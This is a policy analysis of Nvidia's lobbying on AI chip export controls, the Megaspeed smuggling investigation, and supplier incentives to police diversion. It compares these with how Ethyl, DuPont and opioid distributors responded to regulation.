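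Legis1, which tracks legislation, links Nvidia's third-quarter lobbying to a bill to create uniform national AI rules. On 3 December Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, urged Congress to oppose state-by-state regulation, but supporters of federal preemption of state AI laws failed to get it into the defence bill.

Trump then signed an executive order against state AI laws on 11 December. The Revolving Door Project presents the order as following from Huang's visit, but a draft had leaked in November, so the visit could not have prompted the plan. Huang might still have encouraged Trump to go ahead with it, as many others in the industry were doing.

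The order was also weaker than the law the companies had wanted, because a president can't cancel a state law by executive order. It created a Justice Department task force to challenge state laws in court, which can take years and may fail. Issue One calls the order a moratorium on AI regulation, but the state laws due in January still took effect.

The industry therefore spent far more on preemption than Nvidia spent on the GAIN AI Act, and achieved less. This fits Baumgartner's findings, because preemption required Congress to pass something new. Nvidia probably had almost no effect on the outcome, since one more supporter seldom changes the result when so many companies want the same thing. Meta alone spent five times as much as Nvidia on lobbying in 2025, and investors and frontier developers also wanted a national standard.

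### The chip bills in the 2027 defence bill

In 2026, supporters of chip controls again tried to pass them through the defence bill, this time with the AI OVERWATCH Act, the Chip Security Act and the MATCH Act. By mid-October the full House and the Senate Armed Services Committee had each approved a version of the defence bill, according to *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization* (Cooper and Burke, 2026).

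#### Huang's resignation and return

On 12 November, the senior Democrats on the Senate Finance and House Ways and Means committees opened an investigation into the Trump administration's dealings with Nvidia, according to Law360's *Top Dems Launch Probe Into Trump Admin's Nvidia Dealings*.

The resignation led to inquiries into Nvidia's access to the government. Two House committees interviewed Huang on 1 December. Teter testified in a closed session the next day (Bowell, *Nvidia's "bulldog" lawyer ran $10 million lobbying push*, 2026), and Huang appeared before the Senate Banking Committee on 3 December. *Nvidia chip sales to China put commerce secretary under Senate scrutiny* (Scripps News, 2026) reported that senators also planned to question Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, about Nvidia's sales to China. Lutnick was one of the officials Teter had often spoken to.

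Close contact with officials had been Nvidia's main advantage over companies with larger lobbying budgets. After November, members of Congress who helped the company and officials who granted it licences risked having to explain why.

Marketplace's *Could Nvidia's scandals lead Congress to rein in chip sales?* (2026) reported on 3 December that the affair and Huang's testimony were "breathing new life" into the chip bills. Darrell West of the Brookings Institution told Marketplace that Trump would have to sign almost anything in the defence bill because he wanted the military spending. Brendan Steinhauser, who runs an advocacy group that favours AI regulation, gave at least a couple of the measures up to a 65% chance of passing. He expected a bargain in which Trump got Huang back at Nvidia and Congress got more control over chip sales.

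#### Where the bills stand

The final text of the defence bill, which negotiators released late on 8 December, contains all three acts, according to Techkoll's *Förslag till amerikansk försvarslag innehåller tre lagar om chipexport till Kina* (2026). The text was due to go to the House Rules Committee on 9 December and then to both chambers for a final vote. Bloomberg expected Congress to adopt the new controls within days. The GAIN AI Act is not one of the three, so it has been left out of the defence bill for the second year in a row.

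The chip measures are hard to block at this stage because they are part of a much broader defence bill. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026) also covers the State Department, the intelligence agencies, water projects and forests, so a member who dislikes the chip measures would have to vote against all of that to stop them. Combining so much in one bill helped Nvidia in 2025, when the company only needed a few negotiators to leave one measure out, but hurt it in 2026, because there was no separate vote on the measures once they were in the text.

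Huang's resignation can't have started the effort, since senators had announced their plan four months earlier. The package also included the MATCH Act, which restricts chipmaking equipment and would probably help Nvidia. If anger at Nvidia had been the main cause, the two bills that hurt the company should have gained more support than the MATCH Act did. The inclusion of all three suggests that many lawmakers simply wanted tougher controls on China. But the scandal may still have made the White House less willing to defend Nvidia, and lawmakers could have included the MATCH Act as part of a bargain over the whole package.

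Nvidia clearly lost if it wanted the measures removed. But it had also asked for them to be softened, and success there would be harder to see from outside. For example, if negotiators had kept the AI OVERWATCH Act's review of licences but dropped its ban on the most powerful chips, Nvidia would have lost publicly but avoided the provision that would cost it more. The best evidence of what its lobbying achieved in 2026 would come from comparing the final wording with the versions that the House and the Senate committee approved, and finding out who asked for each change.

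## Can chip suppliers be relied on to police where their chips go?

Export controls work only if someone notices diversion, the movement of legally sold chips to a forbidden buyer or country. The supplier is often best placed to notice it. Nvidia knows which companies order from it and can inspect some of their data centres. But it earns money on each sale, while other people bear most of the harm if the chips reach China's armed forces. A supplier that investigates a customer and finds diversion loses that customer's business. American opioid distributors faced a similar conflict, because they had to report suspicious orders from the pharmacies that paid them.

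### When a doubtful sale pays

Suppose a supplier cares only about money and suspects that a customer will pass its chips on to China. The sale is worth making if

profit > *p* × (*F* + *L*)

where *p* is the chance that the government detects and punishes the sale, *F* is the fine, and *L* is everything else the supplier would lose, such as its reputation and export licences.

The disk drive maker Seagate faced this choice in August 2020, when the US extended its controls on Huawei to some products made abroad with American technology. Seagate's only two competitors stopped selling drives to Huawei, but Seagate kept selling and became its sole supplier. Over the next 13 months Seagate sold Huawei about 7.4 million drives, worth $1.1 billion, without a licence, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Imposes $300 Million Penalty Against Seagate Technology LLC* (2023). Seagate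 admitted the conduct and agreed to pay $300 million, which the bureau estimated was more than twice the net profit on the sales.

That profit was therefore less than $150 million. If the fine had been the only risk, the sales would have been worth making as long as Seagate thought its chance of being fined was below about 50%. Seagate was also allowed to pay in quarterly instalments of $15 million over five years from October 2023, as Tom's Hardware's *Seagate Hit with $300 Million Fine for Shipping 7.4 Million HDDs* reported. Discounted at 8% a year, those payments were worth about $206 million at the time of the sales, which raises the break-even chance to about 73%.

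But Seagate didn't hide its sales to Huawei. It announced in September 2020 that it would keep selling to the company, and it later argued that the rule didn't cover its drives. The risk it took was that it had the law wrong. The settlement also included several years of audits and a five-year export ban, which the bureau suspended. With revenue of $10.7 billion in 2021, Seagate had far more to lose from that ban than from the fine.

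Nvidia's profit margins are much higher. At its gross margin of 74.8%, it would earn about $826 million in gross profit on sales of $1.1 billion, so a $300 million fine would leave it well ahead even if punishment were certain. US law allows a fine of up to twice the value of an illegal sale, but even at that maximum, Nvidia would come out ahead on average if its chance of punishment were below 37%.

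Losing business should matter more than a fine to a company of Nvidia's size. On a doubtful $100 million sale with a 10% chance of punishment, Nvidia would make $74.8 million and face an expected fine of at most $20 million. The sale would stop being worthwhile if punishment also cost Nvidia about $550 million in lost business, or roughly 14 hours of its gross profit. This threat deters middlemen less, because a small broker has much less business to lose.

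Nvidia also loses little by refusing a suspicious buyer while chips are scarce. If it sold the same $100 million of chips to another buyer a month later, the delay would cost it about $0.5 million at 8% interest. On these figures, even a supplier that cares only about profit should be careful about whom it sells to in 2026.

If the government punishes only suppliers that knew their chips were being diverted, a supplier has a reason not to inspect its customers, because it may learn something that makes its next sale illegal. To prevent this, US export rules treat deliberate avoidance of the facts as knowledge, but investigators may struggle to prove why a company failed to ask a question.

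Suppliers also have a political reason to play down diversion. Every case they admit strengthens the argument for stricter export laws, which could cost them far more than the profit on a few shipments.

### Megaspeed

Megaspeed is a cloud company in Singapore and an Nvidia customer. The US government suspects it of helping Chinese companies get chips that they can't legally buy. The case became a national scandal in November 2026, when Jensen Huang briefly resigned over reports of his relationship with Alice Huang, a former Megaspeed executive who is not related to him. US authorities suspect her of spying for China. Reuters reported that Beijing has denied it. Prosecutors have not charged her.

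A joint statement by the Department of Commerce and Department of Justice (2026) gives the official timeline. Commerce began investigating Megaspeed in 2024. In May 2025 its investigators asked Nvidia for records of direct and indirect sales to the company, and in June Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed. That month American agents and Singaporean officials inspected Megaspeed and interviewed Alice Huang. The Justice Department then took the lead.

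Nvidia can fairly call its decision to stop selling to Megaspeed voluntary. According to *‘Troubling and potentially telling’* (Gioino, 2026), the government had neither put Megaspeed on its trade blacklist nor sent Nvidia an "is informed" letter, which tells a company that it needs a licence to supply a particular customer. The government may have been too slow to warn Nvidia. But Nvidia acted only after a request for sales records, which is a strong hint, so the episode is weak evidence that it would have cut Megaspeed off without the request.

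#### What prosecutors allege

On 8 December 2026 the Justice Department tied Megaspeed to a smuggling case it had opened in March. Prosecutors originally charged Yih-Shyan Liaw, a co-founder of the server maker Super Micro, Ruei-Tsang Chang, an employee, and Ting-Wei Sun, a broker, over roughly $2.5 billion of servers containing Nvidia chips. The new indictment adds Shuwei Shao, a Chinese electronics executive. Prosecutors say he paid for servers on behalf of Megaspeed and its customers and coordinated the shipments to China.

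Allegedly, more than 1,000 of the servers, including some with Blackwell chips, were for Megaspeed (Farrell, *DOJ links Megaspeed to multibillion-dollar Nvidia-chip smuggling scheme*, 2026). The US attorney in charge said some of Megaspeed's customers had ties to the Chinese military (The Korea Times, *US indicts three on smuggling Nvidia chips to China*, 2026).

No court has tested these claims. Liaw has pleaded not guilty and awaits trial, and the Justice Department describes Chang and Shao as fugitives. Sun signed a plea agreement in September. The charges don't accuse Nvidia or its chief executive, Jensen Huang, of direct involvement (Oreskovic, 2026, *DOJ charges three tech executives in Nvidia chip smuggling scheme involving Megaspeed*). The department has said it has no evidence that Huang broke the law (Scribner, 2026, *DOJ alleges new Megaspeed ties to Nvidia chip smuggling scheme*).

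Several investigations are still open:

- The Justice Department is conducting a criminal investigation of Megaspeed.
- Committees in both chambers of Congress are examining Nvidia's conduct and the government's. The Senate Banking Committee has authorised a subpoena for Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, if he doesn't appear on 17 December (Mollman and Feldman (2026), in *Jensen Huang hearing*).
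- Singapore's police had found no offence by mid-November but were still investigating, according to The Straits Times' *US releases details of Megaspeed probe, says investigation began in 2024* (2026). Tom's Hardware's *Malaysia and Singapore step up Nvidia AI chip probes* reports that both countries have since increased their efforts, and that the company at the centre of the controversy has announced an audit of its restricted chips.

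#### Did Nvidia interfere with the investigation?

The New York Times reported that the Commerce Department halted its investigation of Megaspeed after Nvidia's general counsel, Tim Teter, contacted the investigators in August 2025 (Stanciuc, *Commerce halted its Megaspeed probe after Nvidia's lawyer stepped in*, 2026). Teter reportedly told them he had permission from Jeffrey Kessler, the head of the Bureau of Industry and Security. The story relies mostly on unnamed officials, and the department says it acted "strictly by the book" (Public Trust Tracker, *Commerce Department's Megaspeed export-control inquiry and its transfer to the Justice Department*, 2026).

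If the story is true, suppliers may be able to reduce their own chance of punishment by slowing investigations. The expected penalty would then deter them less than calculated above.

But Jensen Huang's motive may not have been commercial. House investigators asked Teter whether Huang had wanted him to speak to the government about Megaspeed as a favour to Alice Huang. Teter answered that one "must consider the possibility", according to the Republican summary in the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Top Five Takeaways From NVIDIA General Counsel Tim Teter’s Transcribed Interview* (2026). If it was a favour, Nvidia's handling of Megaspeed would be poor evidence of how chip suppliers normally treat a suspicious customer, though it would still show how much can depend on one executive.

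### How Huang's account of diversion changed

In May 2025, Huang told reporters in Taipei that there was "no evidence of any AI chip diversion", Bloomberg reported. He added that some Nvidia systems weigh nearly two tons, so nobody could carry one off in a backpack. Commerce investigators asked Nvidia for its Megaspeed records that month, though perhaps after he spoke. Huang gave similar assurances for years while he built Nvidia's business in China, according to CBS News' *After evasive House hearing, here's what Jensen Huang previously said about China*.

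On 1 December 2026 he told House investigators in a prepared statement that, to the best of his knowledge, Megaspeed had not diverted chips to China. By the end of the interview he had agreed that some Nvidia chips had been diverted there, according to Gregory Meeks, the senior Democrat on the Foreign Affairs Committee. Two days later Huang told the Senate, "Regretfully, I do believe that computers are being smuggled with our chips in it" (Mollman (2026), in *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*).

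Elizabeth Warren accused Huang of lying when he denied diversion. He replied, "It was not a lie", and said he had believed that Megaspeed was not diverting chips. He still maintains that Nvidia never sold restricted chips to a customer it believed was diverting them. This claim could be true even if hundreds of thousands of chips reached China, because it depends on what Nvidia believed.

Nvidia's beliefs about where its chips went depend partly on how carefully it checked. According to the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Top Five Takeaways From Jensen Huang's Transcribed Interview* (2026), Huang could not tell the House how many chips Nvidia had sold to Megaspeed, what checks it had made on the company or why it had stopped selling to it. The chief executive of such a large company may not know the details of every account, but Huang had nearly four weeks to prepare.

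At the Senate hearing, Huang did give a reason for the decision. Nvidia staff had inspected Megaspeed's data centres and had the impression that the company "did not want us to look at some of the boxes". So Nvidia could find warning signs once it sent people to look. Huang also told senators that diversion is hard to control because it probably happens among Nvidia's "customer's customer's customer", Oreskovic reported. This is plausible, since many companies can stand between Nvidia and the final user, but it also means that Nvidia can learn little about where its chips end up from knowing its direct customers.

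### How many chips reach China illegally?

Nobody can count smuggled chips directly, so researchers have to estimate the number. One method is to add up known cases and allow for undetected ones. Another is to compare the number of chips sold in a region with the number that its known data centres could hold. Both depend heavily on guesswork, because known cases may be unusual and chips missing from the data centre count may be in a warehouse.

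The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, estimated in 2025 that smugglers took between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips to China in 2024, with a central estimate of 140,000. Its researchers relied heavily on press reports and other indirect evidence, which partly explains the wide range. In July 2025 the Financial Times found that at least $1 billion of restricted Nvidia chips had reached China in three months, based on sales contracts, company filings and interviews. At about $500,000 for an eight-chip server, $1 billion would buy around 16,000 chips.

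Epoch AI's estimate of 660,000 H100 equivalents by the end of 2025 covers a longer period and measures computing power. A smuggled Blackwell chip counts as more than one H100, so the number of physical chips could be much lower.

Criminal cases suggest a minimum for the number of smuggled chips, if the allegations are true. If a server with eight older chips costs $300,000, the $2.5 billion of servers in the Super Micro case would contain about 67,000 chips, a tenth of Epoch's total. The Justice and Commerce departments said in November that they had charged 17 people in six chip-smuggling investigations under the Trump administration. They could plausibly have missed several times as much smuggling as they found.

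Even Epoch's total is less than 3% of the computing power it expects Nvidia to produce in 2026. Smuggling on that scale can matter a great deal in China, but Nvidia would lose little revenue by stopping it. Nvidia could also miss the smuggling if it looked only at sales figures.

### Would location checks help?

Location verification, which times a chip's reply to a trusted computer, would give suppliers and governments evidence that doesn't depend on a customer's honesty. Shenzhen is about 2,600 kilometres from Singapore, so a signal needs at least 26 milliseconds to travel there and back through optical fibre. If a chip replies to a computer in Singapore within 10 milliseconds, it can't be in Shenzhen. A slow reply proves much less, because ordinary network delays can make a nearby chip look far away.

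This kind of check is most useful for deciding where to send inspectors. It can't show who is using a chip, so a Malaysian data centre that rents its chips to a Chinese developer would pass.

Nvidia already has software, called Fleet Intelligence, which Huang told the Senate helps to locate chips and detect smuggling. Nvidia first described such software in December 2025 as an optional service for data centre operators that reports on the condition, use and location of their chips. Honest operators have good reasons to install it, since it can also reveal faults and wasted power, but an optional system is likely to miss smuggled chips because smugglers have no reason to use it. The Chip Security Act would instead make location verification compulsory.

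#### Nvidia's security objection

Nvidia has long argued against building controls into its chips. In August 2025 its chief security officer, David Reber, wrote that hidden access points and kill switches would be "a gift to hackers and hostile actors" and would damage trust in American technology. If attackers learned how to trigger a kill switch, they could shut down a hospital's or bank's servers.

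This is a strong argument against kill switches but a much weaker one against location checks, because a chip can prove its location without accepting commands or revealing what its owner is computing. Nvidia's recent data centre chips already use the kind of secret key this requires to prove to customers that they are genuine.

Independent studies broadly support this distinction. Asher Brass and Onni Aarne concluded in *Location Verification for AI Chips* (2024) that timing checks were feasible and could probably run on existing Nvidia chips after a software update. *Secure, Governable Chips* (2024), which Aarne wrote with Tim Fist and Caleb Withers, found that many AI chips already have much of the technology that wider controls would need, but warned that current protections might not withstand a well-funded attacker with physical access to the chip. That warning is notable because these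 researchers favour using chips to enforce rules.

Any new feature can contain mistakes, and a database showing where the world's AI chips are would attract spies. Lawmakers could reduce these risks by limiting what the chips report and letting outside experts test the system. Nvidia's use of Fleet Intelligence makes it hard to argue that location reporting is unacceptable in itself. It can more reasonably object to a law that forces one design on every customer or leaves too little time to test it.

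Nvidia has better evidence for its claim about trust. In July 2025 Chinese regulators summoned the company to explain alleged security risks in the H20, citing American proposals to track chips. But Beijing already wanted buyers to choose Chinese chips, so it may have used tracking as an excuse. The incident also didn't end demand, since Chinese companies later ordered millions of Nvidia's weaker graphics cards. Buyers elsewhere might dislike the checks but accept them in return for faster licences.

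### What Nvidia has promised

Huang told the Senate in a written statement that Nvidia has created the posts of chief compliance officer and vice president of global intelligence, and that its board has set up a committee to oversee national security and export controls. He said the chief security officer will report directly to him and the company will strengthen its security policies and training. He also promised to share more information with the US government, and said he had come to recognise that no company can stop smuggling alone.

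These measures could help. Employees could take their suspicions to a compliance chief who can block a sale, and the board committee could act if the chief executive had a personal interest in a customer. But Huang didn't say in his statement whether the new compliance chief can overrule the sales team. Having the security chief report directly to Huang also looks odd after a scandal about Huang's own judgment.

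Nvidia announced all this under intense pressure from Congress, and could cut the budget or weaken the rules once attention moves elsewhere. Seagate's settlement dealt with that risk by requiring audits for several years and keeping the threat of an export ban in place. Nvidia could accept something similar without waiting for a penalty. It could let independent auditors inspect a random sample of its customers' data centres each year, and publish how many chips the auditors couldn't find and how many customers it cut off as a result.

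## How suppliers in other industries responded to safety rules

Ethyl Corporation, DuPont and the large American drug distributors all sold to other businesses and resisted rules on products that harmed the public. Enough time has passed to see how serious the harm was and what ended each dispute. The cases can be compared by how much of each company's income was at stake, whether it had a substitute to sell, where its customers stood, who controlled the evidence, and what changed the outcome.

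### Ethyl and leaded petrol

Petrol can ignite at the wrong moment in a high-compression engine and make it knock. A small amount of a lead compound prevents this. General Motors, DuPont and Standard Oil began selling leaded petrol through Ethyl Corporation in August 1924, according to the website Environmental History. Other additives would have worked, but General Motors' researchers thought lead would earn more. In the 1920s lead poisoning killed five workers at a New Jersey refinery, according to *Relation of blood lead levels and lead in gasoline*, a research review. Production resumed after a short break.

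By the early 1970s Ethyl had new owners and also made plastics, paper and aluminium, but it still depended on lead. In its annual report for 1972, Ethyl Corporation (1973) told shareholders that lead additives provided 34% of its sales and a "substantially higher" share of operating profit. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) expected its planned limits to cut American use of the additives by about 60% by 1978. That cut would have reduced Ethyl's revenue by about a fifth if it had sold all its additives in the United States, but it sold some abroad and hoped to sell more there.

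Ethyl did have a possible substitute, a manganese additive called MMT, but American regulators kept it out of unleaded petrol from 1978 until 1995.

#### Who paid for the research

The lead industry was the main funder of research into lead's effects on health, and could stop scientists from publishing results it had not approved. In *A Personal Perspective on the Initial Federal Health-Based Regulation to Remove Lead*, Bridbord and Hanson (2009) say this is why most studies before the early 1970s favoured the industry. They drafted the EPA's lead rule, so they are not neutral. They recall that a lobbyist for an additive maker offered Hanson a much better-paid job, and that an industry delegation told the head of the EPA that lead was an essential nutrient.

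The industry also had a reasonable scientific argument. People took in lead from food and old paint too, and nobody could say exactly how much of the lead in a child's blood came from petrol. The EPA dropped its first version of the rule, which aimed for a specific level of lead in the air, partly because the available studies did not separate these sources.

#### The carmakers change sides

Oil refiners bought Ethyl's additives and would have to change how they made petrol, so they opposed the rule too. Carmakers, however, came to need filling stations across the country to sell unleaded petrol. The Clean Air Act of 1970 required them to reduce other exhaust pollutants, and they chose to do it with catalytic converters, which lead ruins. General Motors had helped to create Ethyl, but its new cars could not use Ethyl's main product. The EPA ordered larger filling stations to offer unleaded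 petrol from July 1974.

Carmakers could oppose leaded gasoline without agreeing that lead was poisoning children, because it also damaged catalytic converters. Environmental Law Reporter's *D.C. Circuit Voids EPA Plan to Lower Lead Content of Gasoline* noted that nobody disputed the damage to converters, while there was little agreement about the effects on health.

Converters would have removed lead from petrol slowly, as drivers replaced their old cars. The EPA issued a separate health rule in late 1973 to speed this up. Refiners would have to cut the average lead content of all their petrol from about 2.25 grams per gallon to 0.5 grams over five years. The EPA expected lead emissions to be 60–65% lower in 1980 than in 1971.

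Ethyl, DuPont, other additive makers and the refiners sued over the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA)'s rule on lead in petrol. A three-judge panel of the federal appeals court in Washington struck the rule down in December 1974, but the full court restored it by five votes to four in *Ethyl Corporation v. Environmental Protection Agency* (1976). The majority wrote that the industry had for years "refused to accept the developing evidence". It decided that the EPA could act on a significant risk without first proving that lead from petrol had harmed anyone.

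In 1986 the EPA lowered the limit on lead to 0.1 grams per gallon of leaded petrol, and Congress banned leaded petrol for road vehicles from 1996. Bridbord and Hanson report that the share of young American children with high levels of lead in their blood fell by 98% between the late 1970s and 1999–2002. Limits on lead in paint and food cans also helped.

The industry had warned that the rule could close as many as 50 refineries, but only one owner, whose refinery was small and old, blamed the rule for a closure. Ethyl also survived. In its *1994 Financial Review*, the company reported that lead additives still provided 22% of its sales and 56% of its operating profit, although almost nobody in North America still used them in cars. It had raised its prices abroad as its sales volume there fell.

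### DuPont and ozone-depleting chemicals

DuPont sued the EPA alongside Ethyl over lead, but about 12 years later it gave up its opposition to limits on another of its products, chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs). Manufacturers used these non-toxic gases in refrigerators, aerosol sprays and insulating foam, and to clean electronics. According to *There's Money in the Air* (Maxwell and Briscoe, 1997), DuPont had more than half of American CFC production capacity and nearly a quarter of the world's in the mid-1970s. CFCs provided only about 2% of DuPont's profits and a similar share of its sales.

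In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland proposed that CFCs rise into the upper atmosphere and destroy the ozone that protects people from ultraviolet light. DuPont and other producers spent $3–5 million on academic research and asked the government to wait two or three years for the results. DuPont promised to stop making CFCs if credible research found a significant threat. It also warned that CFCs supported more than 200,000 American jobs.

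Some customers moved away from CFCs before the US government required it. In 1975 Johnson Wax announced that it would remove CFCs from its aerosols, and other makers of household products followed, which put up to a quarter of DuPont's CFC business at risk. The US government then banned most aerosol uses. European governments did not, and American producers lost an estimated 20% of the world market. Companies that needed CFCs for refrigeration and air conditioning continued to support DuPont, and in 1980 they joined it in an alliance against wider limits.

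For a few years, scientific forecasts seemed to support DuPont's request for more time. In 1982 and 1983 the National Academy of Sciences lowered its forecast of ozone loss to 2–4%, from 16% a few years earlier, and DuPont stopped paying for research on substitutes. DuPont had also funded research on CFCs, but in 1985 British scientists whose work it did not control reported a large seasonal hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica.

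In June 1986 two DuPont scientists began reviewing the evidence, and they concluded that continued growth in CFC production would damage the ozone layer in almost every scenario they tested. That September the company announced support for an international limit on production. A year later governments signed the Montreal Protocol and agreed to halve production by 2000. In March 1988 DuPont said it would stop making CFCs, and in 1990 the treaty's members agreed to end production by 2000.

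#### Why DuPont changed its position

DuPont said it phased out CFCs because of scientific evidence. It later told Congress that it had acted voluntarily, more than two years before the treaty required a complete phase-out. The scientific explanation fits its 1988 decision well. *Du Pont*, a hostile account by Greenpeace, quotes the company as writing in March 1988 that "scientific evidence does not point to the need for dramatic CFC emission reductions". Later that month, an international panel reported ozone losses over the northern hemisphere, and DuPont announced its phase-out within about a week. Its commercial prospects could hardly have changed that quickly.

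The evidence explains the 1986 decision less well, because scientists were still arguing about whether CFCs had caused the hole.

Another explanation is that DuPont expected to profit from substitutes. CFCs were no longer very profitable because producers could make more than they could sell, while substitutes were expected to cost customers five to ten times as much. If DuPont sold a third as much at six times the price, its revenue would double. But customers would not pay that while cheap CFCs were legal, so DuPont needed governments to restrict CFCs. *Why It Pays to Become a Rule Maker*, in MIT Sloan Management Review, quotes a DuPont manager as saying of a product's life, "This is an industry where you make money at the beginning and the end."

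DuPont had identified several substitutes for CFCs by the late 1970s but still opposed wider CFC limits in 1980. The prospect of selling substitutes therefore can't by itself explain why the company changed its position in 1986.

The threat of rules that bound only American firms better explains the timing of DuPont's support for a treaty. DuPont had already lost business to European producers because of the aerosol ban. In 1986 the environmental manager of its CFC division and the director of the industry alliance both thought strict American rules were inevitable unless the industry acted. A treaty would bind European producers too, and could allow a longer transition. DuPont wanted 20 to 30 years, while the EPA wanted ten. Maxwell and Briscoe report that DuPont's support depended on US officials' assurances that European producers would gain no advantage from the treaty.

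All three explanations are probably partly right. The ozone hole made new American rules likely, which made a treaty attractive to DuPont, and the substitutes let it comply and perhaps earn more. The evidence in 1988 then turned a limit into a phase-out. It also mattered that DuPont was risking only 2% of its profits, while Ethyl would have had to give up its main source.

DuPont's next move suggests that commercial interests still mattered. It argued against a ban on HCFCs, a group of CFC substitutes that also damage the ozone layer, though much less than CFCs do. Congress limited HCFCs anyway and taxed some of the extra profit from scarcer CFCs. Electronics companies also disappointed DuPont by switching to water-based cleaning instead of waiting for its new products.

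### Drug distributors and opioids

Drug distributors buy medicines from manufacturers and deliver them to pharmacies and hospitals. Anyone in the United States who handles opioid painkillers needs a registration from the Drug Enforcement Administration (DEA). Distributors must also report suspicious orders, such as those that are unusually large or don't fit the pharmacy's normal pattern. John M. Gray, speaking for the distributors' trade association, said the wording of this duty had not changed since 1973 (*Statement from John M. Gray*, 2017).

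The large distributors carry almost every kind of medicine, so opioids were a small part of their sales and they didn't need a substitute. They had more to fear from losing a DEA registration than from losing opioid sales. The DEA can issue an immediate suspension order, which stops a company from shipping any controlled drug from the affected warehouse, without first holding a hearing. Pharmacies that want one supplier for everything might then go elsewhere.

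Pharmacy chains, which were the distributors' customers, joined wholesalers and drugmakers in supporting a 2016 law that made suspensions harder, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Amid opioid epidemic, rules for drug companies are loosened* (2016). The DEA had previously taken action against some of the companies that backed the law.

#### Reports that nobody used

Each distributor knew what it had sent to a pharmacy, but only the DEA received shipping records from all of them, and it made poor use of the information it had. The Justice Department Office of the Inspector General's *Review of the Drug Enforcement Administration's Regulatory and Enforcement Efforts* (2019) found that about 1,400 manufacturers and distributors had to report suspicious orders, but the DEA's central database contained reports from only eight of them. The others sent their reports to local offices, and the agency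 could not find those reports when the inspectors asked. The DEA also allowed manufacturers to produce more than four times as much oxycodone in 2013 as in 2002.

Gray complained that distributors had reported hundreds of thousands of suspicious orders without hearing whether the reports were useful. He also said the DEA kept reinterpreting the rule in letters to the industry. These complaints are fair, but they don't explain why a distributor would fill an order it had good reason to suspect.

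The early penalties were small for companies of this size. In January 2017 McKesson, one of the three largest drug distributors, agreed to pay $150 million, less than one day's revenue, to settle claims that it had failed to report suspicious orders.

#### Did the 2016 law weaken the DEA?

Before 2016, the DEA could suspend a company's registration if it found an "imminent danger to the public health or safety", which the law did not define. The *Ensuring Patient Access and Effective Drug Enforcement Act of 2016* defined it as a substantial likelihood of an immediate threat that someone would die, suffer serious injury or abuse a drug unless the DEA suspended the registration. In less urgent cases, the Act also let a company submit a plan to correct its mistakes, which could persuade the DEA to drop or delay its action.

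The distributors' association had campaigned for the law for several years, and Pharmaceutical Commerce called its passage "a feather in the cap" for the group. The National Law Review noted that both chambers passed it by unanimous consent.

Critics said the new definition would make it too hard to stop a dangerous company. Robert Patterson, a former acting head of the DEA, told the inspector general that the agency could not meet the standard if the harm had happened a year before investigators presented the case. The distributors thought this limit was reasonable, because the DEA had sometimes suspended companies that had already corrected the problem. Some patients' groups feared that suspensions would leave people in pain without medicine. HNF, a patients' charity, was one of more than 30 groups that asked Congress to keep the law.

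The DEA had mostly stopped using suspension orders before the law passed:

| Year to September | Immediate suspension orders |
|---|---|
| 2011 | 59 |
| 2012 | 45 |
| 2013 | 14 |
| 2014 | 8 |
| 2015 | 5 |
| 2016 (law passed in April) | 10 |
| 2017 | 6 |

The inspector general heard several explanations for the fall in orders. The DEA had finished a crackdown on Florida pain clinics that accounted for many of the earlier orders. In 2012 a judge had criticised the agency's evidence against the distributor Cardinal Health, though he let the suspension go ahead after seeing more evidence. DEA investigators and lawyers also worked badly together. The inspector general concluded that it was too early to measure the law's effect.

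In December 2017 the DEA told the Senate that it had issued nine suspension orders since the law passed, all against pharmacies and practitioners such as doctors. The law had changed how the agency used these orders but had not removed its authority to issue them, according to *Statement of Demetra Ashley* (Ashley, 2017). Eleven companies or practitioners had submitted correction plans, and the DEA had not dropped or delayed its action against any of them. The agency still wanted Congress to change the law.

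None of the nine orders was against a distributor, but the DEA rarely suspended distributors before the law either. In 2011 and 2012, only four of its 104 orders were against anyone other than practitioners and pharmacies. At that rate, there would be about a 70% chance that nine orders included no distributors or manufacturers, even if the law had changed nothing. So although the law's terms were better for distributors, there is little evidence that it changed who the DEA suspended.

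Lawsuits eventually cost the distributors far more than the DEA's penalties. Thousands of state and local governments sued drug companies, and in 2019 the courts released DEA records of how many pills each company had shipped to each pharmacy. In 2022 McKesson, Cardinal Health and AmerisourceBergen finalized a settlement to pay up to $21 billion over 18 years, without admitting wrongdoing. If they pay the full amount in equal yearly installments, its present value is about $11 billion at an 8% discount rate. The settlement came about ten years after the DEA's suspension orders peaked.

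### What AI chip suppliers have in common with them

Nvidia depends more on its main product than any of these companies did.

| | Ethyl | DuPont | Opioid distributors | Nvidia |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income at stake | 34% of sales, and more of profit | About 2% of profit | A small share of sales, but also their registrations | 93% of revenue comes from data centres |
| Substitute to sell | A weaker one, which regulators restricted | Yes, at a higher price | Not needed | None |
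| Customers | Refiners stayed; carmakers broke away | Aerosol makers left; refrigeration companies stayed | Pharmacy chains stayed | Divided over export limits and slowing AI |
| Who held the evidence | Mostly the industry, until about 1970 | Independent scientists | The DEA, which used it badly | Developers know most about the models; Nvidia knows its direct customers |
| What changed the outcome | Converters and a court ruling | The ozone hole, a treaty and substitutes | Lawsuits by states and local governments | Not yet decided |

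The first row gives some support to the view that income explains resistance, because Ethyl had the most to lose and never accepted the case against lead during the fight over the 1973 rule. But DuPont resisted limits on CFCs for 12 years to protect a very small part of its business. Perhaps a supplier with a small stake finds it easier to stop resisting, but is no less likely to resist at first.

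#### Customers who break with their supplier

Frontier developers have broken with Nvidia over slowing AI, much as carmakers broke with Ethyl over leaded gasoline. Carmakers had to meet pollution limits and developers have to answer for what their models do, problems that Ethyl and Nvidia did not share. Refiners sided with Ethyl because limits on lead would have cost them money too.

A rule on buyers can therefore change what they want from their supplier. If a law required developers to prove how they were using their chips, they would want chips that made this easy to prove, and Nvidia could no longer object that customers don't want such features. This worked for unleaded petrol because carmakers could not sell their new cars without it. But if developers could satisfy the law with a written statement, they would have no reason to ask Nvidia for these features.

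#### Duties to report diversion

Opioid distributors' duty to report suspicious orders is the closest match to the proposed rules on chip diversion. The DEA's nearly empty database of those reports should concern supporters of the Chip Security Act. Officials would need enough staff to read chip suppliers' reports, and should tell suppliers which ones were useful.

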